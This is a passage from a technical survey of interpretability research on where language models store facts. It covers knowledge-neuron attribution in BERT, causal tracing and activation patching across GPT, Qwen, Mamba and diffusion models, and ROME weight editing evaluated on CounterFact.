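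Dai and colleagues applied this to activations, with zero as the baseline. If a is a neuron's activation on the prompt and P(z) is the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets that activation to z, the score is

Attr = a · ∫ P′(αa) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where P′ is the gradient of P. In practice they approximated the integral with 20 steps:

Attr ≈ (a / 20) · [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

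Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Because only one neuron varies in this definition, its exact score is P(a) − P(0), the amount by which the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

A neuron can score highly for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as its role in grammar. Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it, but not these unrelated neurons. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the prompt's highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold on more than a set percentage of the fact's prompts. This percentage started at 70 for each relation, and they adjusted it in steps of five until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The small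 number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of the method's settings, and is not independent evidence that BERT stores facts compactly.

### The capital of Ireland

For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the method gives BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scores each MLP neuron at the blank by its effect on the probability of "Dublin". If the highest score for a prompt were 0.10, all neurons above 0.02 would pass. The method repeats this for each wording of the prompt and keeps the neurons that pass on enough of them. With nine wordings and a 70 per cent threshold, a neuron would have to pass on at least seven. For this fact two neurons remained, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10.

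Dai and colleagues then collected web texts that mention both Ireland and Dublin, hid "Dublin", and measured the two neurons' average activation. The average was highest, at 6.36, for a text about a trip to Dublin, "the capital and largest city of Ireland". It was 1.27 for a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination and −0.30 for one about enjoying the "Dublin experience". The neurons evidently respond to more than the two names. But the sentences with the highest activation also contain the word "capital", so these examples don't show whether the neurons respond to Ireland's capital or to capitals in general.

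Over all facts, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that contained both subject and object, with the object hidden. It was 0.019 on texts chosen only for the subject, with a random word hidden, and −0.018 on random prompts. This supports the idea that the neurons respond to their facts, but the first two groups differ in both how the texts were chosen and which word was hidden. The hidden word is always a name or term of the right type in the first group but can be any word in the second, so neurons that promote city names, for example, would also produce a difference.

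### Zeroing and doubling the neurons

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same selection with a neuron's activation as its score.

| Measure | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
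| Change in the answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The baseline mostly selected neurons that are active regardless of the fact. The attribution method found almost completely different neurons for different relations, but two facts with the same relation share more than one of their roughly four neurons, so some of the neurons may correspond to the relation more than to the individual fact.

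Setting about four of 36,864 neurons to zero has a large effect for such a small change, but the percentages are relative. An answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and BERT might still rank it first. Most of the probability remains without the knowledge neurons, so other neurons or other parts of the network also support the answer. The zeroing test also favours the method, which selected neurons by their estimated effect on this same probability. The doubling test is more independent, because the selection score uses only activations between zero and the original level.

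According to Synced (2021), a technology news site, the first version of the paper reported larger changes, a fall of 37.03 per cent and a rise of 46.42 per cent. A commenter in the forum thread *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers* argued that, even on those figures, the neurons do not seem to contain all the model's knowledge about a question, and that nothing showed they had no other functions.

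### Updating facts and erasing relations

The key-value view suggests a way of editing a fact without further training. If a neuron's value pushes the prediction towards certain words, changing the value should change the answer. To replace the object of a fact, Dai and colleagues altered the value of each of its knowledge neurons:

new value = old value − e(old object) + 8 · e(new object)

where e is the word's embedding. They left out neurons that 10 per cent or more of the relation's other facts shared, to limit side effects. For each relation they took ten facts that BERT knew and picked a random new object of the same type, such as another city.

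When Dai and colleagues edited the values of knowledge neurons to write in a new answer, BERT's answer changed in 48.5 per cent of cases and became the intended one in 34.4 per cent. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7 per cent of answers and never produced the intended one. Dai and colleagues judged the effect on other facts to be small. Knowledge neurons are therefore much better places to write a new answer than random neurons, though about half of the answers did not change. A successful edit does not show that the old answer was stored in these values, because the edit adds the new word's embedding at eight times its normal size, which could work in any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt.

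They also tried to erase whole relations that can reveal personal information. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and set their values to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the correct text.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
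|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 | 2,996.0 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 | 5,202.0 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +10.1% |

The damage is clearly greatest in the intended relation, but "erasing" overstates it. If the perplexity refers to the answer word alone, its rise from 28.0 to 38.3 means that the typical probability of the right country fell from about 3.6 to about 2.6 per cent. For birthplaces, the typical probability was below 0.1 per cent before the operation, so there was little knowledge to remove.

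### Top layers and the choice of position

Most knowledge neurons lie in BERT's topmost layers. Dai and colleagues saw this as consistent with Geva and colleagues' 2020 finding that semantic patterns and word-like values appear in the upper layers. In GPT models, by contrast, causal tracing soon pointed to the middle MLP layers.

Scoring neurons only at the blank may explain part of the result. There, the state in an upper layer has already received information about "Ireland" and "capital" through attention. A neuron that turns this information into the word "Dublin" would score highly, as would a neuron that retrieved the fact. MLP neurons at the token "Ireland" might have contributed something about the country several layers earlier, but this method cannot detect them. In an autoregressive model the question would be different, since the state at the subject cannot depend on later words.

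The evidence for the key-value view came from autoregressive models. Geva and colleagues expected it to extend to BERT, but neither of their studies tested this. Dai and colleagues tested only a masked model, on single-word blanks, and left open how knowledge neurons interact and whether a model can use them in reasoning. *MemoryLLM* (2026) nevertheless describes knowledge neurons as "responsible for storing distinct facts", a stronger claim than partial effects at one position can support. Niu, Liu and colleagues re-tested the thesis in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) and called it an oversimplification at best. The decomposition into keys and values has lasted better because it is a property of the MLP formula. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still uses it for neurons involved in arithmetic.

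## Causal tracing, 2022

Dai and colleagues had scored BERT's neurons only at the blank, whereas Meng and colleagues studied autoregressive models and examined every token position and layer. Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores individual hidden states and measures how much of the answer's probability each one recovers. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

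### Three runs of the model

Causal tracing uses three kinds of run on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The experimenter saves every hidden state and records the probability of "Seattle", P(clean).
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space", "Need" and "le" before the first layer and leaves the other six tokens alone. The noise has a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings. The probability of "Seattle" is now P(corrupted).
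3. In the restored run, the model starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as normal from one clean state and many damaged ones, and give P(restored).

Two differences summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

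The total effect measures how much the answer's probability depends on the subject's name, and the indirect effect measures how much of that probability returns when a single state is restored. The experimenter repeats the restored run for each token at each layer, which makes 432 runs (9 tokens × 48 layers) for this prompt in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten noise samples for each prompt.

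Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, and that restoring the state at "le" after some middle layer raises it to 0.5 (a value invented for this example). The total effect is 0.922 and the state's indirect effect is 0.499. The fractional effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, about 0.54, so restoring this one state recovers a little over half of the probability lost to the noise. Meng and colleagues reported plain differences in probability. Several later studies report the fraction, which makes it easier to compare models with different levels of confidence.

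### The origin in mediation analysis

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In Judea Pearl's 2001 example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the patient's health and an indirect one through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

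Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to language models by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between the text and the prediction. In their study of gender bias, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect on this ratio, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man". To find the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

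Vig and colleagues could compute these effects for each sentence instead of estimating them from a population, because a language model can process the same sentence under any number of interventions. A medical researcher, by contrast, can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In causal tracing, the noisy prompt corresponds to the "nurse" prompt and the intact subject to "man", and the hidden states are the mediators. Meng and colleagues did not use the direct effect, which they found noisy and uninformative.

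### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. They took prompts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built for testing edits, and kept those for which the model's continuation named the right object before any other capitalized word. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.47 per cent in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 points.

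The 8.47 per cent that remains after the noise is added probably comes partly from the template-based guessing that Cao and colleagues had found in BERT, since "is in the city of" still makes large cities more likely when the subject is unreadable. The indirect effect is calculated relative to the corrupted run, so it excludes most of this guessing and measures what the subject's name adds.

The strongest average effects were in two regions of the grid. The table gives them in percentage points. Layers are numbered from 0. Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored these outputs in ten adjacent layers at once.

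| What they restored | Token | Peak layer | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | 32 | about 8.0 |

The last figure is the difference between the restored and corrupted probabilities, 16.5 and 8.47 per cent. (For the first row, an appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 per cent, which would make the effect about 6.5 points instead of 8.7.)

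Meng and colleagues expected the "late site", at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, because the model's prediction is computed from the state at that position, so restoring the final state there must bring back the whole answer. The new finding was the "early site", at the last subject token in the middle layers, many layers and several tokens before the prediction. Restoring a single state there recovers 8.7 of 18.6 points, about 47 per cent. The MLP layers contribute most at the early site and attention contributes most at the late one.

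The early site could be an artefact, because the last subject token is also the last token to receive noise. To test this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The early site stayed where it was, with somewhat weaker effects. They also computed integrated gradients, the attribution method that Dai and colleagues had adapted, on the same prompts. The resulting maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLP layers.

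Facts vary considerably around this average. Restoring the state at the last subject token, with the best layer chosen separately for each fact, raises the answer's probability to 19.5 per cent on average. For some facts, a different token is decisive. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, restoring the states at "Windows" brought back "Microsoft", but restoring those at "Player" did not. The model's answer for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters depended on "Mitsubishi", and its answer for where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame". This last case resembles the guesses from names that Poerner and colleagues found in BERT. A trace shows which tokens lead to the right answer, regardless of whether the model has memorized the fact or inferred it from a French title.

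Traces of two smaller versions of GPT-2, GPT-J, and GPT-NeoX, a model similar to GPT-J with 20 billion parameters, also had two sites, though the peak layers differed between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a visible effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention parameters may hold part of the factual association, or that a model with fewer layers may have to gather the tokens of the subject's name within one or two layers.

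### Cutting the MLP layers out of the path

Restoring a clean state at the last subject token could have a strong effect because that state already contains the information needed to recall the fact, or because later MLP layers can compute that information from it. To separate these cases, Meng and colleagues restored the state as before but froze every MLP output at that token at its value from the corrupted run, so that later MLP layers could not respond to the restored state.

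When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP layers, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept almost all of theirs. A clean state from the lowest layers therefore helps only if the middle MLP layers can process it, whereas states in the upper layers already contain the middle MLP layers' contribution. Freezing attention at the same token instead produced no such gap between lower and higher layers.

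From these results they formed the localized factual association hypothesis, which holds that MLP modules in a range of middle layers store factual associations and recall them when the model processes the subject's last token. Each module receives a vector that encodes the subject and produces a vector that encodes properties the model has memorized about it. The modules' outputs add up in the hidden state, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the prompt's last token, where the model predicts the object.

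Meng and colleagues conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. They based this on an earlier finding that swapping the order of transformer layers has little effect on a model's behaviour. Causal tracing did not test the conjecture, so they tested it by editing the model's weights.

The freezing experiment is the study's best evidence that MLP layers do something essential at the subject, but it doesn't establish what they do. The result would be the same if these layers recalled that the Space Needle is in Seattle or if they performed a more basic step that later layers need to find the city, such as identifying "Space", "Need" and "le" as the name of a particular tower.

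### What a restored state can show

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run, from noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Causal tracing is a form of denoising.

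Denoising and noising can give opposite answers. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if both A and B are intact. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still damaged, so denoising misses both. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either brings the answer back, but damaging either in a clean run changes nothing, so noising misses both. A component with a strong effect in a causal trace may therefore be one of several that can each produce the answer, and a component with a weak effect may still be necessary if it works only in combination with another.

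Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to illustrate a further problem. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", although the model also needs the head and the embedding of "Peace" to produce the word. This happens because the neuron's restored value comes from the clean run and already includes the result of the earlier steps.

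The same is true of the state at "le" after layer 15, which includes everything that sixteen layers computed from an undamaged name. Restoring this state shows that it can carry enough information for the model to answer "Seattle". The weights that supplied this information could belong to any of those sixteen layers. Some of the relevant weights could also be in later layers, if the state only identifies the tower and the model works out the city at a later position. Freezing the MLP outputs narrows these possibilities for the subject position but leaves later positions untouched.

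A trace also detects only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but misses any that respond the same way to both, such as components that prepare the model to name a country. Causal tracing damages only the subject, so its maps show how information about the Space Needle travels but reveal much less about how the model processes "is in the city of".

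### Noise, windows and the choice of metric

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how far the results depend on the details of the method. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it by another of the same kind and number of tokens, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at the last subject token, using 145 pairs of factual prompts assembled from Meng and colleagues' data. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

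Zhang and Nanda (2023) suspected that noise pushes the model into states that never occur with real text. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads place an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" makes them split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads work normally and attend to "John". Restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads recovers the full effect on the prediction under replacement, but only about half under noise.

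Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation instead of three made the total effect too small to trace. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a noise level only slightly below the original can let the model recover the right completion. They noted in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, though three of the 2026 studies described below use it.

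Restoring adjacent layers together also makes the peak more pronounced. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With Meng and colleagues' noise and metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. Joint restoration may stop damaged information from re-entering between the restored layers, or the layers may have a combined effect that none of them has alone. In either case, a peak reported "at layer 17" for a ten-layer window is the effect of restoring all ten layers.

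A third choice is the metric. Probabilities respond unevenly to changes in the logits. In the earlier example, if "Seattle" and "Portland" were the only possible answers, probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.923 would correspond to logit differences of about −6.9, 0 and 2.5. The restored state would then recover 54 per cent of the lost probability but 74 per cent of the lost logit difference. A state that recovered half of the lost logit difference would raise the probability only to about 0.10, recovering 11 per cent of the lost probability. Measuring probability therefore exaggerates the contrast between states with strong effects and states with moderate ones.

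In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, this affected the last subject token, the position named in the hypothesis. They divided the summed effects of the MLP layers at that token by the summed effects at the middle tokens of the subject's name.

| How they damaged the subject | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

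With noise and logit differences, the middle tokens of the name mattered more than the last one. Probability is also a poor metric for finding components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall far below a value already close to zero in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda recommend using replacement and logit differences where possible, and restoring single layers before trying windows. These results weaken the case for a sharply defined MLP site more than the case for the last subject token as a whole, because their factual experiments patched MLP outputs, not complete hidden states.

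### Other autoregressive transformers

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using noise corruption on 100 known facts. Most GPT and LLaMA models had the familiar MLP site at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, attention in the first few layers also had a large indirect effect at that token. The DeepSeek models tested were smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one, and each resembled the Qwen or LLaMA model it had started from.

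Choe and colleagues ran two further tests, which gave conflicting results about how much attention matters in Qwen models. They first repeated the freezing experiment on the layers where the effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the MLP outputs removed 83.6 per cent of the indirect effect, and freezing attention only 8.3 per cent. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 69.5 and 31.3 per cent, so attention mattered less in Qwen by this test. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia passages about it. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this count in most Qwen models.

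Choe and colleagues trust the second test more, because attention can pass information along alternative paths when one is frozen, and they conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention layers. A simpler explanation is also possible. Early attention has to collect the rest of the name at the last subject token, and a model that cannot connect "le" with "Space" will produce few words related to the tower, wherever it stores the facts. The pattern is also not confined to Qwen, since blocking early attention caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B too, and one of the DeepSeek models based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues say the cause of the differences remains unclear.

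### Mamba

Mamba is a family of autoregressive language models without attention or MLP layers. Each block passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through a state-space model, which keeps a running summary, and a separate gate regulates the flow. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b and in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Following Zhang and Nanda's advice, they corrupted prompts by swapping the subject instead of adding noise, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played".

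Mamba's hidden states had both sites, an early one at the last subject token and a late one at the end of the prompt. The division was even sharper than in the transformer. States up to about layer 46 had strong effects only at the subject, after which the effect moved to the last token. Since these experiments used ordinary text, the two-site pattern cannot be only a product of noise.

The components of a Mamba block had less distinct roles than attention and MLP layers do. The state-space output had strong effects only at the late site, like attention in GPT models. But Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component with strong effects only at the early site, where the hypothesis would place recall. When they cut individual paths, as Meng and colleagues had done with MLP outputs, the block's final output matrix mattered most at both sites. The Mamba results therefore support the claim about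 position and depth, but give little evidence for or against the claim that a separate kind of module stores the facts.

### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with masks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Like BERT, it lets the subject's tokens attend to the words after them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with autoregressive models of the same size and depth. Park and Jo added noise to the subject and measured the fractional effect on the answer at the first mask.

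All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The peaks were lower and more spread out in the diffusion models. This gap remained when Park and Jo compared only facts to which both models of a pair gave similar clean probabilities, so differences in confidence don't explain it. Early attention also had a smaller effect in Qwen2.5 and Dream, which was trained starting from Qwen2.5's weights, in line with Choe and colleagues' traces.

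A second study of LLaDA, Guo, Mao and Guo's *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), reached a more specific result by using the model's own mask instead of noise. They masked the object in the clean run and both subject and object in the corrupted run. With windows of ten layers, the effect at the subject peaked in layers 0 to 8 and again in layers 18 to 25. When they examined one layer at a time, only the attention of layer 0 had a large effect, a fraction of about 0.24, while no single MLP layer exceeded about 0.03. They concluded that the second peak was an artefact of adding up many small effects, the problem Zhang and Nanda had warned about. Restoring the attention of layer 0 together with MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.943 of the answer, and restoring the MLP layers alone recovered 0.781.

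To find out what the first attention layer contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one group of tokens at a time. Attention to the words of the relation preserved 84 per cent of the layer's effect, and attention within the subject's name preserved 21 per cent. The state at the subject in LLaDA therefore already contains information about the relation. In an autoregressive model, that state cannot depend on words that follow the subject. So although the same site matters in both kinds of model, the states there contain different information.

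### Speech and mixtures of experts

SpiritLM is a model built on Llama 2 that processes both text and speech, which is converted into discrete tokens. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to it, using 754 of Meng and colleagues' prompts as both text and synthetic speech. For written prompts, the traces were nearly identical to those of Llama 2. For spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, though still detectable around the subject. Modica and colleagues could not tell whether the model uses factual recall less for spoken prompts or whether the method works less well on speech. They had to estimate which stretch of sound corresponded to the subject, and a speech recognizer got 19 per cent of the words in the synthetic prompts wrong.

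In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether the effect of restoring such a layer comes from a single expert. They used 128 facts to select a layer and an expert, then tested them on 128 others. In each case they added noise to the subject and measured the logit difference between the true object and a false one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4 per cent of the layer's effect. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the selected expert did worse than other active experts in the same layer, but the selected pair did better than other pairs.

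Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their experiment doesn't test whether these models have an early site at the subject. Restoring Qwen3's expert never made the true object the model's top prediction in the test set, so even that expert didn't store the complete answer.

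## Rewriting single facts in MLP weights, 2022

Causal tracing does not change a model's weights, so it could not show that the middle MLP layers store facts. Meng and colleagues tested whether they do by editing the weights. They reasoned that if one of these layers stores the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, replacing Seattle with Paris in that layer should make the model place the tower in Paris however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other buildings. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer for each fact.

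### An output matrix as a memory

ROME treats W, the output matrix (W_out) of one MLP layer, as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972. W maps a key k, the activations of all the layer's neurons at one token, to a value Wk, the vector that the layer adds to the running sum. Geva and colleagues had used "key" and "value" for the weights of single neurons, whereas a key here is a pattern of activity across the whole layer, which has 6,400 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

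One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are their values, the best W makes WK as close as possible to V, measured by squared error. To insert a new pair (k, v), one looks for a matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as well as it can and also satisfies Ŵk = v exactly. Bau and colleagues had posed this problem for an image-generating network in 2020 and solved it by numerical optimization. For an MLP matrix, Meng and colleagues derived a formula:

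1. Because W is the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.
2. The extra condition Ŵk = v adds a term with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), so that Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W) C = Λkᵀ.
4. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update, Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
5. Putting this into Ŵk = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

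In the numerator, v − Wk is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so its rows are all multiples of one another and it has rank one, hence the method's name. The update can still change every entry of W, about ten million numbers in GPT-2 XL.

The old values V no longer appear in the result, and the old keys appear only through C. Nobody knows which keys the model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the activations at 100,000 tokens of varied Wikipedia text.

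The algebra holds whether or not W stores facts. If V is defined as the layer's current outputs, W fits it perfectly, and the same formula gives the matrix that maps k to v while disturbing the layer's other outputs least. The method can therefore run on any matrix with an input and an output, and Sen Sharma and colleagues applied it to several matrices in Mamba, which has no MLP layers. Only the edited model's behaviour can be evidence about whether a matrix stores facts.

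### A worked example in two dimensions

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, with rows (1,0) and (0,1), so that every key returns itself. The new pair is k = (1,0) and v = (0,1). Then C⁻¹k = (1,0), the denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1, and

Λ = (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1)

The added matrix Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (−1,0) and (1,0), so Ŵ has rows (0,0) and (1,1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
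| (1,0), the edited key | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (0,1), at right angles to it | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (0.6,0.8), overlapping it | (0.6,0.8) | (0,1.4) |

The edited key now returns v, and the key at right angles to it is unaffected. The overlapping key receives 0.6 of the change, −0.6 in its first number and +0.6 in its second. In general, the output for any other key q changes by

(v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

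If the key for another Seattle tower is similar to the Space Needle's, the edit also shifts the location the model recalls for that tower partway toward Paris.

The matrix C reduces this interference for keys that resemble common ones. Suppose the second number in a key is usually large in ordinary text, so that C has rows (1,0) and (0,9). Let the key to edit be (1,1). Without C, the key (0,1) would receive half of the change. With C, it receives a tenth, while the key (1,0) receives nine tenths. The edit thus acts mainly along directions that are rare in ordinary text.

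### Choosing the key and the value

ROME reads the key at the last subject token, "le" in the running example. Meng and colleagues chose the 18th layer of GPT-2 XL (layer 17 counting from 0) because it is at the centre of the MLP effects in their causal traces. For GPT-J they used the sixth of 28 layers, a default that Hase and colleagues also attribute to averaged causal tracing.

The activations at "le" vary with the text in front of the name. To obtain a key that works in many contexts, Meng and colleagues had the model generate 20 short random texts, ten of five tokens and ten of ten, placed each before the subject's name and averaged the results:

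k = (1/N) · sum over prefixes x(j) of k(x(j) + subject)

(The paper's main text mentions 50 texts, but its appendix mentions 20.) Computing the key without prefixes lowered the overall editing score, defined below, from 89.2 to 86.1, and using 60 prefixes did not raise it.

Since the state at "le" cannot depend on the words after it, the relation can enter only through the value. To find the value, ROME keeps the weights fixed, substitutes a trial vector z for the MLP layer's output at "le", and adjusts z by gradient descent for up to 20 steps to minimize

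average over prefixes of −log P("Paris" | prefix + prompt) + λ · D

The term D uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities after "The Space Needle is a" differ from those of the unedited model. It discourages what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which the edited model treats the tower as another kind of thing. The constant λ sets the weight of D. The resulting z becomes v, and the formula writes the pair into W. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

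ROME finds v by gradient descent through all the later layers. If other layers still add vectors that favour "Seattle", the optimization can find a v strong enough to outweigh them. ROME can therefore change the answer without removing all the stored information that supports the old one.

### The CounterFact tests

On zsRE, an existing question-answering dataset, ROME made the new answer the model's top prediction for 99.8 per cent of 10,000 edits. But zsRE tests for side effects on randomly chosen unrelated questions, and an edit is more likely to affect similar subjects. Many of its new answers are also easy to insert because they are already likely predictions for the model. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to make both tests harder. They derived its 21,919 records from ParaRel and Wikidata, and each record gives a false fact to replace a true one.

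In one record, the edit changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The record includes the edit prompt, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Ten neighbourhood prompts are about other organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, whose locations the edit should not change. The record also has openings for longer passages, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by".

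The three main measures are percentages of prompts:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object ("Glasgow") a higher probability than the true one ("Ankara") on the prompt used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for the reworded prompts, and measures generalization.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true object still has the higher probability, and measures specificity.

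An overall score takes the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

Each measure compares only the probabilities of the true and false objects. A model that gave "Glasgow" 2 per cent, "Ankara" 1 per cent and "Istanbul" 60 per cent would therefore pass the efficacy test. The unedited GPT-2 XL gives the false object a higher probability than the true one on 22.2 per cent of the edit prompts. It gives the true object the higher probability on only 78.1 per cent of the neighbourhood prompts, so an edit without side effects would score 78.1 there, not 100.

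### ROME against other methods

Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, making each edit separately. Their baselines included fine-tuning, which trains the MLP output matrix of one layer on the new statement, and a constrained version that limits how much any weight can change. Another baseline, MEND, uses a second network, trained in advance, to predict the weight change for a new fact.

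| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

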